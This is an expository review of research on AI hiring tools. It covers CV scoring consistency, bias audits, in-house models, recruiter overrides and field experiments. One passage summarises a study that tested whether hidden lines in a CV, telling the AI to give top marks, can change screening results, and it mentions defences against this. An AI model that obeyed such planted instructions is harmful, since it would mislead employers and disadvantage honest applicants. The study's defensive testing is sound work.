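This works less well for fit scores. An applicant can check whether they have the required degree, but someone who scored 68 when the threshold was 70 can't tell whether the score was a mistake. The example also assumes an exceptionally accurate tool. At 95% accuracy, the software would make 1,000 errors instead of 20, and the company would need many more people to review challenges.

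All 16 employers agreed to follow the ICO's recommendations, and *Next steps* confirms that the ICO has given them a deadline. The ICO had already audited suppliers of hiring tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations to them. It noted then that suppliers often design a tool to support decisions, but employers use it to make them.

### The same CV with different scores

Even a conscientious reviewer may trust a score too much if they assume the tool would give the same one again. In January and February 2026, Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested whether two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, scored CVs consistently. Its *Humanless Resources*, published in July, reports that both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs.

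Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group opened free trial accounts as an employer and used its own past job descriptions to post ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each wrote a plain CV and submitted it once to each of the ten adverts for their role. They then repeated this with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from their job history and the advert.

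| Platform and role | Scores for the person's own CV | Scores for the ChatGPT CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 | Differed by up to 0.44 |
| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 | 4.57, with one score of 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% in eight of ten cases | 55% and 78% |

The legal officer's scores matter most because they fall on both sides of a plausible cutoff. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 6, the same CV would sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The technologist's own CV would always fail, even though its scores also varied.

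If the ten legal officer scores followed a bell curve, their range of 1.73 would suggest a standard deviation of about 0.56. An applicant who would average 6.5 over many attempts would then score below 6 nearly one time in five. Averaging four scores per application would reduce that to about one time in 25. This rough estimate comes from a single CV, so other applicants' scores might vary more or less.

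Both platforms gave higher scores to the ChatGPT CVs, even though these lacked the names of employers and universities and still contained placeholders where the degree should have been. Averaging scores would not correct a consistent preference like this. Talenteria (2026) replied that it does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the advert's wording contains more matching terms. For a recruiter, this still means that a high score may partly reflect how closely someone copied the advert.

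Privacy International then set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6. All the technologist applications should have failed, but the software put only two in the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, and other applications with the same score were not put in the folder. The group suspected a technical fault. An employer that relies on a threshold should check that the software applies it.

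Talenteria also had a "knockout" feature that accepted written answers. Privacy International set up a question asking which coding languages the applicant knew, and entered Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. An applicant who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the label "No match". A technical recruiter might well have wanted to talk to this person, although the result would be fair if the job required Java and C#. Talenteria said customers should use these questions for strict requirements such as a licence. The ICO's exemption for knockout questions probably would not cover this feature, because the software evaluates an answer instead of applying a yes-or-no rule.

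The group also took 16 AI video interviews using scripted answers. The legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviews weren't quite identical, since the AI sometimes generated different follow-up questions. The applicants always answered these by saying they would have to get back to the interviewer. In some sessions, the AI repeated a question or stopped until the applicant prompted it.

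At the time, a recruiter who disagreed with an applicant's score could move the applicant to another folder but could not change the score. A colleague who took over the vacancy would still see the low score and might assume the first recruiter had made a mistake. Talenteria has since let recruiters replace the score with their own.

Talenteria has also moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family and now extracts more specific criteria from each job description, so its current scores may be more consistent. But it releases a new version about once a month, so two people who apply for the same job a week apart may get scores from different versions. The employer would have to rescore everyone to compare them fairly. Manatal, which described its AI features as a beta version, did not reply.

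Talenteria reasonably points out that two qualified recruiters may also judge a CV differently. Privacy International did not test recruiters, so its results can't show that people are more consistent. But they do show that a reviewer shouldn't treat a small gap between two scores as a real difference between the applicants. The tool's written explanation isn't an independent check on the score, because the same system produces both. One summary described an applicant as having under three years of relevant experience, below a seven-year threshold for a higher score, and the applicant still got 7 out of 10.

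### Missing audits in New York City

New York City requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of their AI hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

A later search also found few audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

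These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it gives the tool's output enough weight, and employers judge this for themselves. When a company's website shows no audit, a reader can't tell whether the company ignored the law, decided the law didn't cover its tool, or doesn't use such a tool. Some employers may have chosen not to use one because of the law, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. Researchers looking for audits would miss that effect.

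A December 2025 audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company may account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved.

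The agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that publishes a poor audit is therefore easier to catch than one that publishes nothing. Complaints could help, but only from applicants who know about the tool. Columbia News Service reported penalties of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, which are small amounts for a large company.

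Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and they advise employers to expect more structured enforcement.

### What a published impact ratio can show

When an employer publishes an audit, an applicant can see how often the tool selected people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it gave them high scores. If one group's rate is well below 80% of the highest group's rate in a large sample, that is a good reason to investigate. If the employer publishes comparable figures every year, a drop in that percentage may mean that a change to the tool or the job requirements has put the group at a disadvantage.

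A good impact ratio is less informative. A tool that scored applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for choosing staff. The ratio would not reveal the inconsistency that Privacy International found, as long as the errors affected each group equally. New York's audits also leave out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

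Combining jobs can hide a problem. Suppose the retailer uses one tool to hire for its warehouse and its call centre.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Call centre | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 260 of 500 (52%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.96 |

The combined ratio looks excellent because most of the women applied for the job with the higher pass rate. A woman applying to the warehouse is still much less likely to pass than a man.

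An audit of the tool also leaves out what people do with its output. In the retailer's original vacancy, the tool passed 60 of 300 women and 100 of 400 men, a ratio of 0.8. If recruiters then choose 10 of those women and 30 of those men for a live interview, the ratio for the process up to that point falls to 0.44, but the published figure for the tool would still be 0.8. An employer that wants to know whether human review reduces bias has to calculate the ratio before and after the review. Gerchick et al. note that even some auditors who have done this work argue that the city's audits aren't full evaluations of hiring tools.

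### Audits of language models

Researchers can test a language model more directly by changing only one detail of an application. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) did this with CVs and found that models disadvantaged those with Black and female names. Puutio and Lin (2025) ran 2,000 simulated applications through ChatGPT, which tended to favour elite education. The order of the answers also influenced its output. An employer could test for order effects by shuffling the applications and running the tool again.

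*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models score interview answers instead of CVs. The researchers recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland answering five general interview questions. They used software to transcribe the recordings and replaced names and places with neutral labels. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash act as recruiters and score each transcript from 1 to 5 on measures that included how hireable the person seemed.

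The Indian transcripts got lower scores than the UK ones on every measure, even though the models could not see anyone's name. Features such as sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary explained only part of the gap. When the researchers added names to the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions, the scores did not change significantly.

The two groups differed in more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from the researchers' own university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. Everyone in the UK group spoke English as a first language, and the transcription software may have made more errors with Indian accents. Some of the gap could therefore come from real differences in the answers or from mistakes in the transcripts. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones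 may score differently.

The experiment gives employers a reason not to rely on removing names. The way someone writes or speaks can still affect a model's score, and a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell when this happens. An employer that uses AI to score interviews could have people rate a sample of the recordings without seeing the AI's scores, then check whether the two sets of ratings differ more for applicants who speak English as a second language.

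## Company records on in-house models and overrides

Unlike outside testers, an employer that builds its own hiring model can check what the model learned from, which suggestions recruiters followed and sometimes how the people they chose turned out. The records that researchers have analysed give a mixed picture of human judgement. Recruiters at Jobindex contacted women and men more evenly than the company's AI would have alone. At 15 companies that bought a hiring test, the people hired by managers who overruled it more often left sooner.

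### Why employers build and what they take on

The main attraction of an in-house model is control. The employer decides which records the model learns from and what it should predict. The employer can also look up why an applicant received a particular score, change the weights, and keep the same version until the vacancy is filled. It may also avoid sending CVs to another company. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which tests AI screening for the Japanese job market, argues that companies should use open-source language models they can run themselves. Its system took up to 51% less time per CV than OpenAI's GPT models.

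An in-house model can also suit the employer's jobs better. Goldman Sachs built a CV tool that tries to match applicants with the division where they would fit best (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*).

Building a model in-house can be cheaper for an employer with a very large number of applicants. For example, if a supplier charges £1 to score each applicant and an in-house model costs £150,000 a year plus 10p per applicant, building saves 90p per applicant. The in-house model is then cheaper above about 167,000 applicants a year (£150,000 / £0.90). At these invented prices, the retailer with 1,000 applicants should buy from the supplier.

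In return, the employer has to validate the model, work that a supplier might otherwise do. This means checking that people with high scores do the job better. The retailer will learn how its 10 hires perform, but not how the other 990 applicants would have done. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes a similar problem with models trained on career histories, which show the job moves people made but leave out good matches that never happened.

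The employer also has to test for bias, which requires data on far more than 10 hires, and repeat its tests when the jobs, the applicants or the model change. In the EU, the employer takes on a developer's legal duties too.

### Training a model or adding an interface

Many tools that employers call their own may run on someone else's model. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters, four of whom named an internal system, tool or language model. Such a label could mean that the company trained a model on its own hiring records, or that it wrote instructions for a general language model and put its own interface on top.

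*Zara* (2025) describes a recruiting system of the second kind, although its developers adapted some of its models with further training. It runs mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with other language models and a search function that supplies relevant documents. Applicants who fall short in an interview can ask for detailed feedback by email. The paper is the developers' own account of their product. A company with this kind of system controls the instructions and the documents, but it can't inspect how the main model reaches a score, and it depends on OpenAI to keep that model available.

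An employer that uses a general model this way still has to test the whole system. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 job roles to see whether the models could tell candidates apart by relevant qualifications, and whether people without permission could change the screening rules. An applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the AI to give it top marks. Keeping the CV separate from the instructions and stating who may change the rules made the models less likely to follow unauthorized instructions, but how well this worked varied by model and situation.

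Some companies combine the two approaches by using a general model to train a smaller one. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a recruitment service that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini to judge how well CVs matched vacancies on features such as how recent the person's experience was. The service then trained a smaller model to reproduce those judgements.

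The smaller model's answers matched 888 of the 927 values that recruiters recorded, or 95.8%. But recruiters saw the system's prediction before confirming or correcting it, so some may simply have accepted it. They also opened the correction form for only 144 of the 873 candidates they reviewed. The paper therefore calls the result "operational agreement" rather than accuracy.

### How Jobindex's recruiters used its model

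In the much larger Jobindex study, Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that the agency's recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the AI compared the text of the advert with that of CVs and listed the 100 best matches. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs (63%) before searching the CV database themselves, and went straight to their own search for the other 21,695. They contacted an average of 23 people per job.

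The researchers compared how women and men fared using conditional demographic parity. Like the impact ratio, it divides one group's selection rate by another's, but it counts only qualified people and always puts women on top:

P(selected | woman, qualified) / P(selected | man, qualified)

A result below 1 means women had a lower chance than men, and a result above 1 means they had a higher one. The result depends on whom the researchers count as qualified.

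Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, including 40 women and 160 men who are electricians. A recruiter contacts a tenth of the electricians, 4 women and 16 men. Among electricians, the ratio of women's contact rate to men's is (4/40) / (16/160) = 1. Across the whole database, it is (4/1,000) / (16/1,000) = 0.25, although the recruiter treated female and male electricians alike.

For their main scores, Kaya and Bogers count everyone with a searchable CV as qualified, regardless of occupation. A low score may therefore partly reflect which jobs companies wanted to fill. The table shows the average monthly scores.

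| Whom the score covers | Jobs | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: all 100 suggestions | 58,765 | 0.642 |
| AI alone: top suggestions, as many as the recruiter contacted | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Humans alone: people contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Human review: people contacted from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Search that follows: people contacted after the recruiter checked the list | 37,070 | 0.876 |
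| Review and search combined | 37,070 | 0.854 |

If the database had equal numbers of women and men, contacting the AI's top suggestions automatically would reach about 70 women for every 100 men. Recruiters working alone would reach 81, and recruiters who checked the AI's list and then searched would reach 85.

The best evidence that human review changed the outcome comes from the jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list. On those jobs, the AI's top suggestions scored 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list scored 0.791. Both scores come from the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the gap.

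It is unclear how recruiters did this, because the search results hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse shortlist, perhaps without realising it. They also found that the ratio rose at each stage, from 0.734 for the people recruiters saw in the results to 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

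The search that followed scored highest, but recruiters ran it after taking the people they wanted from the list. An employer can't choose that stage by itself, so the combined score of 0.854 is the one to compare with human-only recruiting.

### What the recruiters' choices do to the comparison

The combined score is 0.041 higher than the score for recruiters who skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. (Their text puts this gap at 0.063, which is actually the difference between the follow-up searches and human-only recruiting.)

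But recruiters chose when to use the AI, often according to how difficult the job seemed and its industry. If they skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, their human-only score would be lower even if the AI had no effect on them.

The AI's lists suggest that this happened. The AI produced a list for every job, even when the recruiter ignored it, so the lists show how the checked and skipped jobs differed before recruiters acted. Its top suggestions scored 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters checked them, which implies roughly 0.68 on the skipped jobs. The same calculation for all 100 suggestions gives 0.659 on checked jobs and about 0.61 on skipped ones.

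The two groups of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03 to 0.05, which is similar to the 0.041 gap between combined and human-only recruiting. The choice of jobs could account for most or all of the apparent benefit of adding AI. Jobindex could settle this by showing the list for only a random half of its vacancies.

The rise in the combined score over the 27 months is also hard to interpret. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the score for the AI's top suggestions rose too, even though Jobindex never retrained the model. The researchers think this may reflect changes in who had a CV in the database, which could have affected the recruiters' choices as well.

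Occupation doesn't explain all of the gender gap. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of the 87 job categories. Women's contact rate was 0.59 times men's for electricians and 0.73 times men's in childcare, where women had almost two-thirds of the CVs. In executive management, it was 1.39 times men's. These categories are broad, so women and men in the same one may still have had different qualifications or experience.

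Jobindex usually doesn't learn whom its clients hire, so the study can't show whether human review found better workers. Of the people Jobindex contacted, 14.9% replied positively. Jobs with a more even gender ratio had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so Jobindex did not seem to lose interested candidates by contacting men and women more evenly.

The study covers one agency, and Kaya, who works there, was the only author with access to the data. The researchers inferred gender from first names where people had not stated it, but the trends were the same when they used only stated gender.

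Other agencies have recruiters add to the AI's suggestions. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a firm whose recruiters take top-ranked candidates from a matching tool and add people from other sources, such as LinkedIn. The account is based on interviews with two recruiters and a software developer at the firm, and it doesn't measure whether the extra searching changes who gets hired.

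### Amazon's abandoned CV model

Jobindex's AI may have learned some of its preference for men from choices that recruiters made before September 2021, when they could still see names and photos. Amazon's CV model is the best-known example of a model that learned a company's past patterns and repeated them. Dastin based his account of it on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

Amazon began building a hiring model in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The model was meant to rate applicants from one to five stars, so that recruiters could take the top five from a hundred CVs. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs.

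The training data covered ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models gave little weight to technical skills that most applicants listed. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges.

In 2015, Amazon's own specialists realised that the model was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Dastin doesn't report what test they used. The specialists edited the programs to ignore the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Removing "women's" would not stop a model from using "executed", which a reviewer would be unlikely to recognise as a clue to gender.

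Amazon's models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were close to random. They would have been a poor way to choose staff even if they had treated women and men equally. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. People often leave out these poor results and give bias as the only reason the project ended.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Neither account shows how often a recommendation changed someone's decision.

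Amazon kept a much weaker version to help with basic administrative tasks, such as removing duplicate profiles, so the AI no longer judged applicants. The company also formed a new team to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### An algorithm trained on 40 top performers

Employers can also build a model jointly with a supplier. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, studied a consumer goods company they call MultiCo, which received over 10,000 applications a year for 100 graduate trainee jobs. The supplier provided games that measured applicants' traits and software that analysed video interviews. MultiCo's own data scientists built the algorithm from employees' results. The researchers spent 726 hours observing the work over seven months and attended 110 meetings.

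To create the training data, MultiCo used performance appraisals to pick 40 top-performing employees and asked them to play the games and record an interview. The algorithm then scored each applicant, as a percentage, on how closely their traits matched those of the top performers.

This group is small for a profile of the more than 150 skills and traits that the supplier's software assessed. If the company compared 150 traits and accepted any difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would expect seven or eight false differences even if top performers were no different from anyone else. Managers' appraisals may also reflect their own preferences, which the algorithm would then copy.

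MultiCo said it kept a "human in the loop" at every step. In practice, HR staff met weekly and rejected applicants, but a fixed minimum game score determined whom they rejected.

Staff soon began to make exceptions. They wanted a match of at least 85% for a popular management programme in Germany, but accepted less for a supply-chain programme in the United Kingdom that attracted fewer people. They also let through some applicants who had missed the threshold by one point. The HR manager worried that this was unfair to others, and asked the data scientists for separate thresholds that would stay fixed throughout the recruitment season.

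Hiring managers objected to the rejections. One sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had scored 30% on one measure but had already done the work successfully. Another manager feared that MultiCo would hire people who were all alike.

Recruiters then mistakenly let one group through without applying the algorithm, which gave the company some evidence of the threshold's effect. Someone in that group received a job offer despite scores that would normally have led to rejection. Meanwhile, assessors turned down applicants with a 92% match. An HR manager questioned whether the AI worked, while the manager of the AI team had doubts about the human assessment.

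To settle that argument, MultiCo would have needed to let a larger random group through, hire some of them without seeing their scores, and compare the scores with how well they later did the job. One offer can't settle it, and neither can comparing the AI with the assessors, since both could be wrong.

Developers of such systems also found that they needed recruiters' knowledge. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers wanted it to work without the experts' judgement. But as developers and experts questioned how they knew what made a good candidate, the developers alternated between excluding that judgement and including it. The final system combined machine learning with the experts' judgement.

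Redesigning a hiring tool doesn't necessarily give managers more say over individual applicants. Umeå University's *AI and fairness* (2023), which summarises a talk by van den Broek on a three-year study, describes an HR department that responded to conflict with managers by redesigning its tool and continuing to automate decisions. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2025), in *Is There Fairness in AI?*, conclude that AI strengthened HR's idea of fairness and pushed aside those of other experts. Business Report's *How AI hiring systems may be oversimplifying ‘fairness’* reports that the company's process became more standardised but its pool of candidates gradually narrowed.

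### Managers who overruled a hiring test

MultiCo's teams argued about which judgement to trust without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) had better data on this question, from 15 companies that hired for the same kind of routine service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had bought a test from a supplier, which had chosen its questions by matching earlier applicants' answers with their later performance.

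The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colours but could hire whomever they preferred, so the test served as decision support. The data covered about 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test was introduced.

To check whether the test was useful, the researchers first compared people hired with and without it. They could do this because companies introduced the test at different times in different places. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the companies because half of those who left did so within 99 days, and new staff spent their first weeks in paid training.

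The researchers then counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided this count by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants. For example, suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%.

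The average exception rate was 22%, and some managers consistently made more exceptions than others. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This held among managers in the same location with similar applicants. If the managers who made more exceptions had noticed strengths that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

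The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened job stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The researchers couldn't see job offers, so other explanations are possible. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

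The researchers also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to establish a difference.

Six of the companies had records of output per hour, and these showed no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive staff. The records therefore don't support the possibility that these managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

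The managers in this study had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The jobs were simple, and staff worked alone. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's knowledge may be more useful in hiring for skilled or complex jobs. The study's results are averages, so some managers may have made good exceptions.

The study suggests that overrides aren't necessarily a sign of good oversight. Under Colorado's rules, an override can help show that a person made the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was better. The study doesn't justify deferring to every fit score either, because the test it examined had a record of predicting how long people stayed, a record that Amazon's model and MultiCo's algorithm lacked.

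An employer can run a similar check if it records each applicant's original score, the recruiter's decision and reason, and how each hire turned out. It should also record job offers, so that it doesn't mistake an applicant's refusal for a recruiter's override.

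## Field experiments on human, assisted and automated screening

Field experiments randomly assign real applicants to different hiring processes. Because large random groups should be alike in other ways, comparing them comes closer than company records to showing how the same applicants would have fared under a different process. In a trial with teacher applicants, letting GPT-4 screen applications alone led to more successful hires than human screening, while showing its scores to human evaluators made no difference. Three other studies tested AI in interviews. The four studies suggest that AI helps recruiters when it gives them new information about an applicant, and much less when it assesses answers they have already read.

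### GPT-4 as screener and as adviser

Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, worked with Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that recruits teachers for a fellowship programme. Its applicants answer six open questions online. An evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 6, and anyone who averages at least 3 goes to an assessment centre for in-depth interviews. Lead for Ghana then makes offers to the people with the highest interview scores until it has filled its places.

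The researchers set out their design in the trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wrote the instructions for GPT-4 themselves, using the organisation's own marking criteria, so no hiring-software supplier took part. In July and August 2023, a computer assigned each application at random to one of four groups:

- an evaluator scored the answers alone;
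- an evaluator scored the answers, then saw GPT-4's scores and could revise their own;
- an evaluator did the same, but also saw GPT-4's reasons;
- GPT-4's scores alone decided whether the applicant went through.

Lead for Ghana did not know which group an applicant belonged to, so that knowledge could not sway its interviewers.

Screening by GPT-4 alone raised later hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with screening by evaluators alone, implying a rise from about 15% to about 26%. Evaluators who saw GPT-4's advice chose no better and were no more productive than those who didn't. Awuah and colleagues found that evaluators systematically disregarded the advice because they didn't believe the AI could distinguish between signals of a good teacher.

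The 11-point gain may be imprecise. The researchers hoped for at least 400 applications, or about 100 in each group. In groups of that size, a difference between 15% and 26% would have a standard error of 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, would run from about 0 to 22 points.

The order in which evaluators saw the scores probably matters a lot. They had to read and score an application before GPT-4's view appeared, so the advice could not save them any reading time. To follow it, they also had to change a judgement they had just made. A recruiter who sees a fit score before opening the file might follow it far more often, so the trial doesn't show that people ignore AI advice in general. (Experiments on reviewers test this more directly.)

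Having recruiters record their own view before seeing advice could help an employer under Colorado's rules, but it may also make recruiters less likely to use good advice. In Ghana, evaluators who worked in this order did not use advice that would apparently have improved their choices.

Automation covered only one step in this trial. People interviewed every applicant GPT-4 passed, so they could still turn down a weak one. Nobody reconsidered the applicants it rejected. Some of them may have been good teachers, but if GPT-4 had rejected more strong applicants than the evaluators did, the group it screened should have had fewer successful hires.

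The result also dates from 2023, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A current model might mark the answers better, but more applicants now use chatbots to write them. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimates from experiments that employers and investors screen 4% to 9% less accurately when applicants and entrepreneurs have access to ChatGPT. Access improved accuracy in some settings, including among people from non-English-speaking countries. An employer that screens written answers today would need to run its own trial.

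### AI interviews with recruiters deciding

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of work, in which AI conducted interviews and recruiters made every hiring decision. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a recruiter, a phone interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. PSG had already piloted the agent, which used technology from a supplier the researchers could not name.

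The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would decide. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
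| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed one month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, a difference of 1.03 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6). Job starts also rose by 18% and the share of applicants still employed after a month by 17%, which suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows that more applicants were still employed after a month because more had started, since those who started after an AI interview were no more likely to stay for a month than other starters.

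The AI's interviews were more thorough than the recruiters'. Half of them covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, compared with about 7% of the AI's interviews. But the AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and the applicant refused to talk to it in another 5%.

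The trial changed both who conducted the interview and whether the interviewer also judged it, which makes the cause of the extra offers harder to identify. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, while the AI's interviews were judged by a recruiter who had not taken part and knew an AI had asked the questions. The extra offers could come from better questions or from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. PSG could test this by having one recruiter conduct an interview and another judge it.

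Recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI had done the interview. Among people who applied in person, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, but by only 4.4 points when the AI had. The same increase in the language test score raised it by 10.8 points after a recruiter's interview and 13.6 points after the AI's. Recruiters seem to have trusted an interview less when they had not done it themselves, and to have looked for confirmation in the test.

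This review took time. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the median wait from first contact to the offer decision was 6.7 days with an AI interview and 2.6 days with a human one. The AI could call applicants sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days with AI interviews, compared with 19 days with human ones.

Only 15% of the recruiters who answered a survey had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, and 36% had expected fewer. An updated version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the same 12% gain and no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

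### An interview report for the recruiter

An AI interview can also add a step to hiring instead of replacing one. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, which covers junior technical jobs at micro1, the recruitment platform that built the AI interviewer. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

Applicants spent 30 to 40 minutes answering the AI's questions and doing a short coding task. The AI then rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and sent a report to a recruiter, who drew up a shortlist. A hiring manager conducted the final interview and passed or failed the applicant without seeing the report or knowing which group the applicant was in.

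The larger of the two trials was for a single job, junior frontend engineer, and attracted 36,838 applications. The researchers dropped everyone who had applied more than once, which left 34,493 people. They randomly assigned 25,536 to a process with an AI interview and 8,957 to ordinary CV screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. In the final interview, 19 finalists from the AI-interview group passed (54%), compared with 12 from the CV-screening group (34%).

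A difference of seven people is weak evidence, regardless of how many people applied. The gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so the 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 43 points. The AI interview could have made the shortlist slightly worse or more than doubled its success rate. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, they got a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, with an interval of about 3 to 49.

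The AI group was also nearly three times as large but supplied the same number of finalists, so its recruiters could be more selective. This advantage alone produced a gap of 4.5 points in one simulation by Aka and colleagues. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, and those who did may have been keener to find a job. The trial therefore tests the whole process, including who drops out, not just the value of the report.

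The researchers ran another trial to isolate the effect of the report. They advertised four technical jobs and included the 1,108 applicants who completed an AI interview. Recruiters saw a CV and an automatic CV score for every applicant, and also saw the report for a randomly chosen half. Among the 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 34).

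This is the better evidence for decision support, because everyone did the same interview and only the recruiter's information changed. But each recruiter worked in only one of the two groups, so some of the gap could come from more skilled recruiters happening to get the reports.

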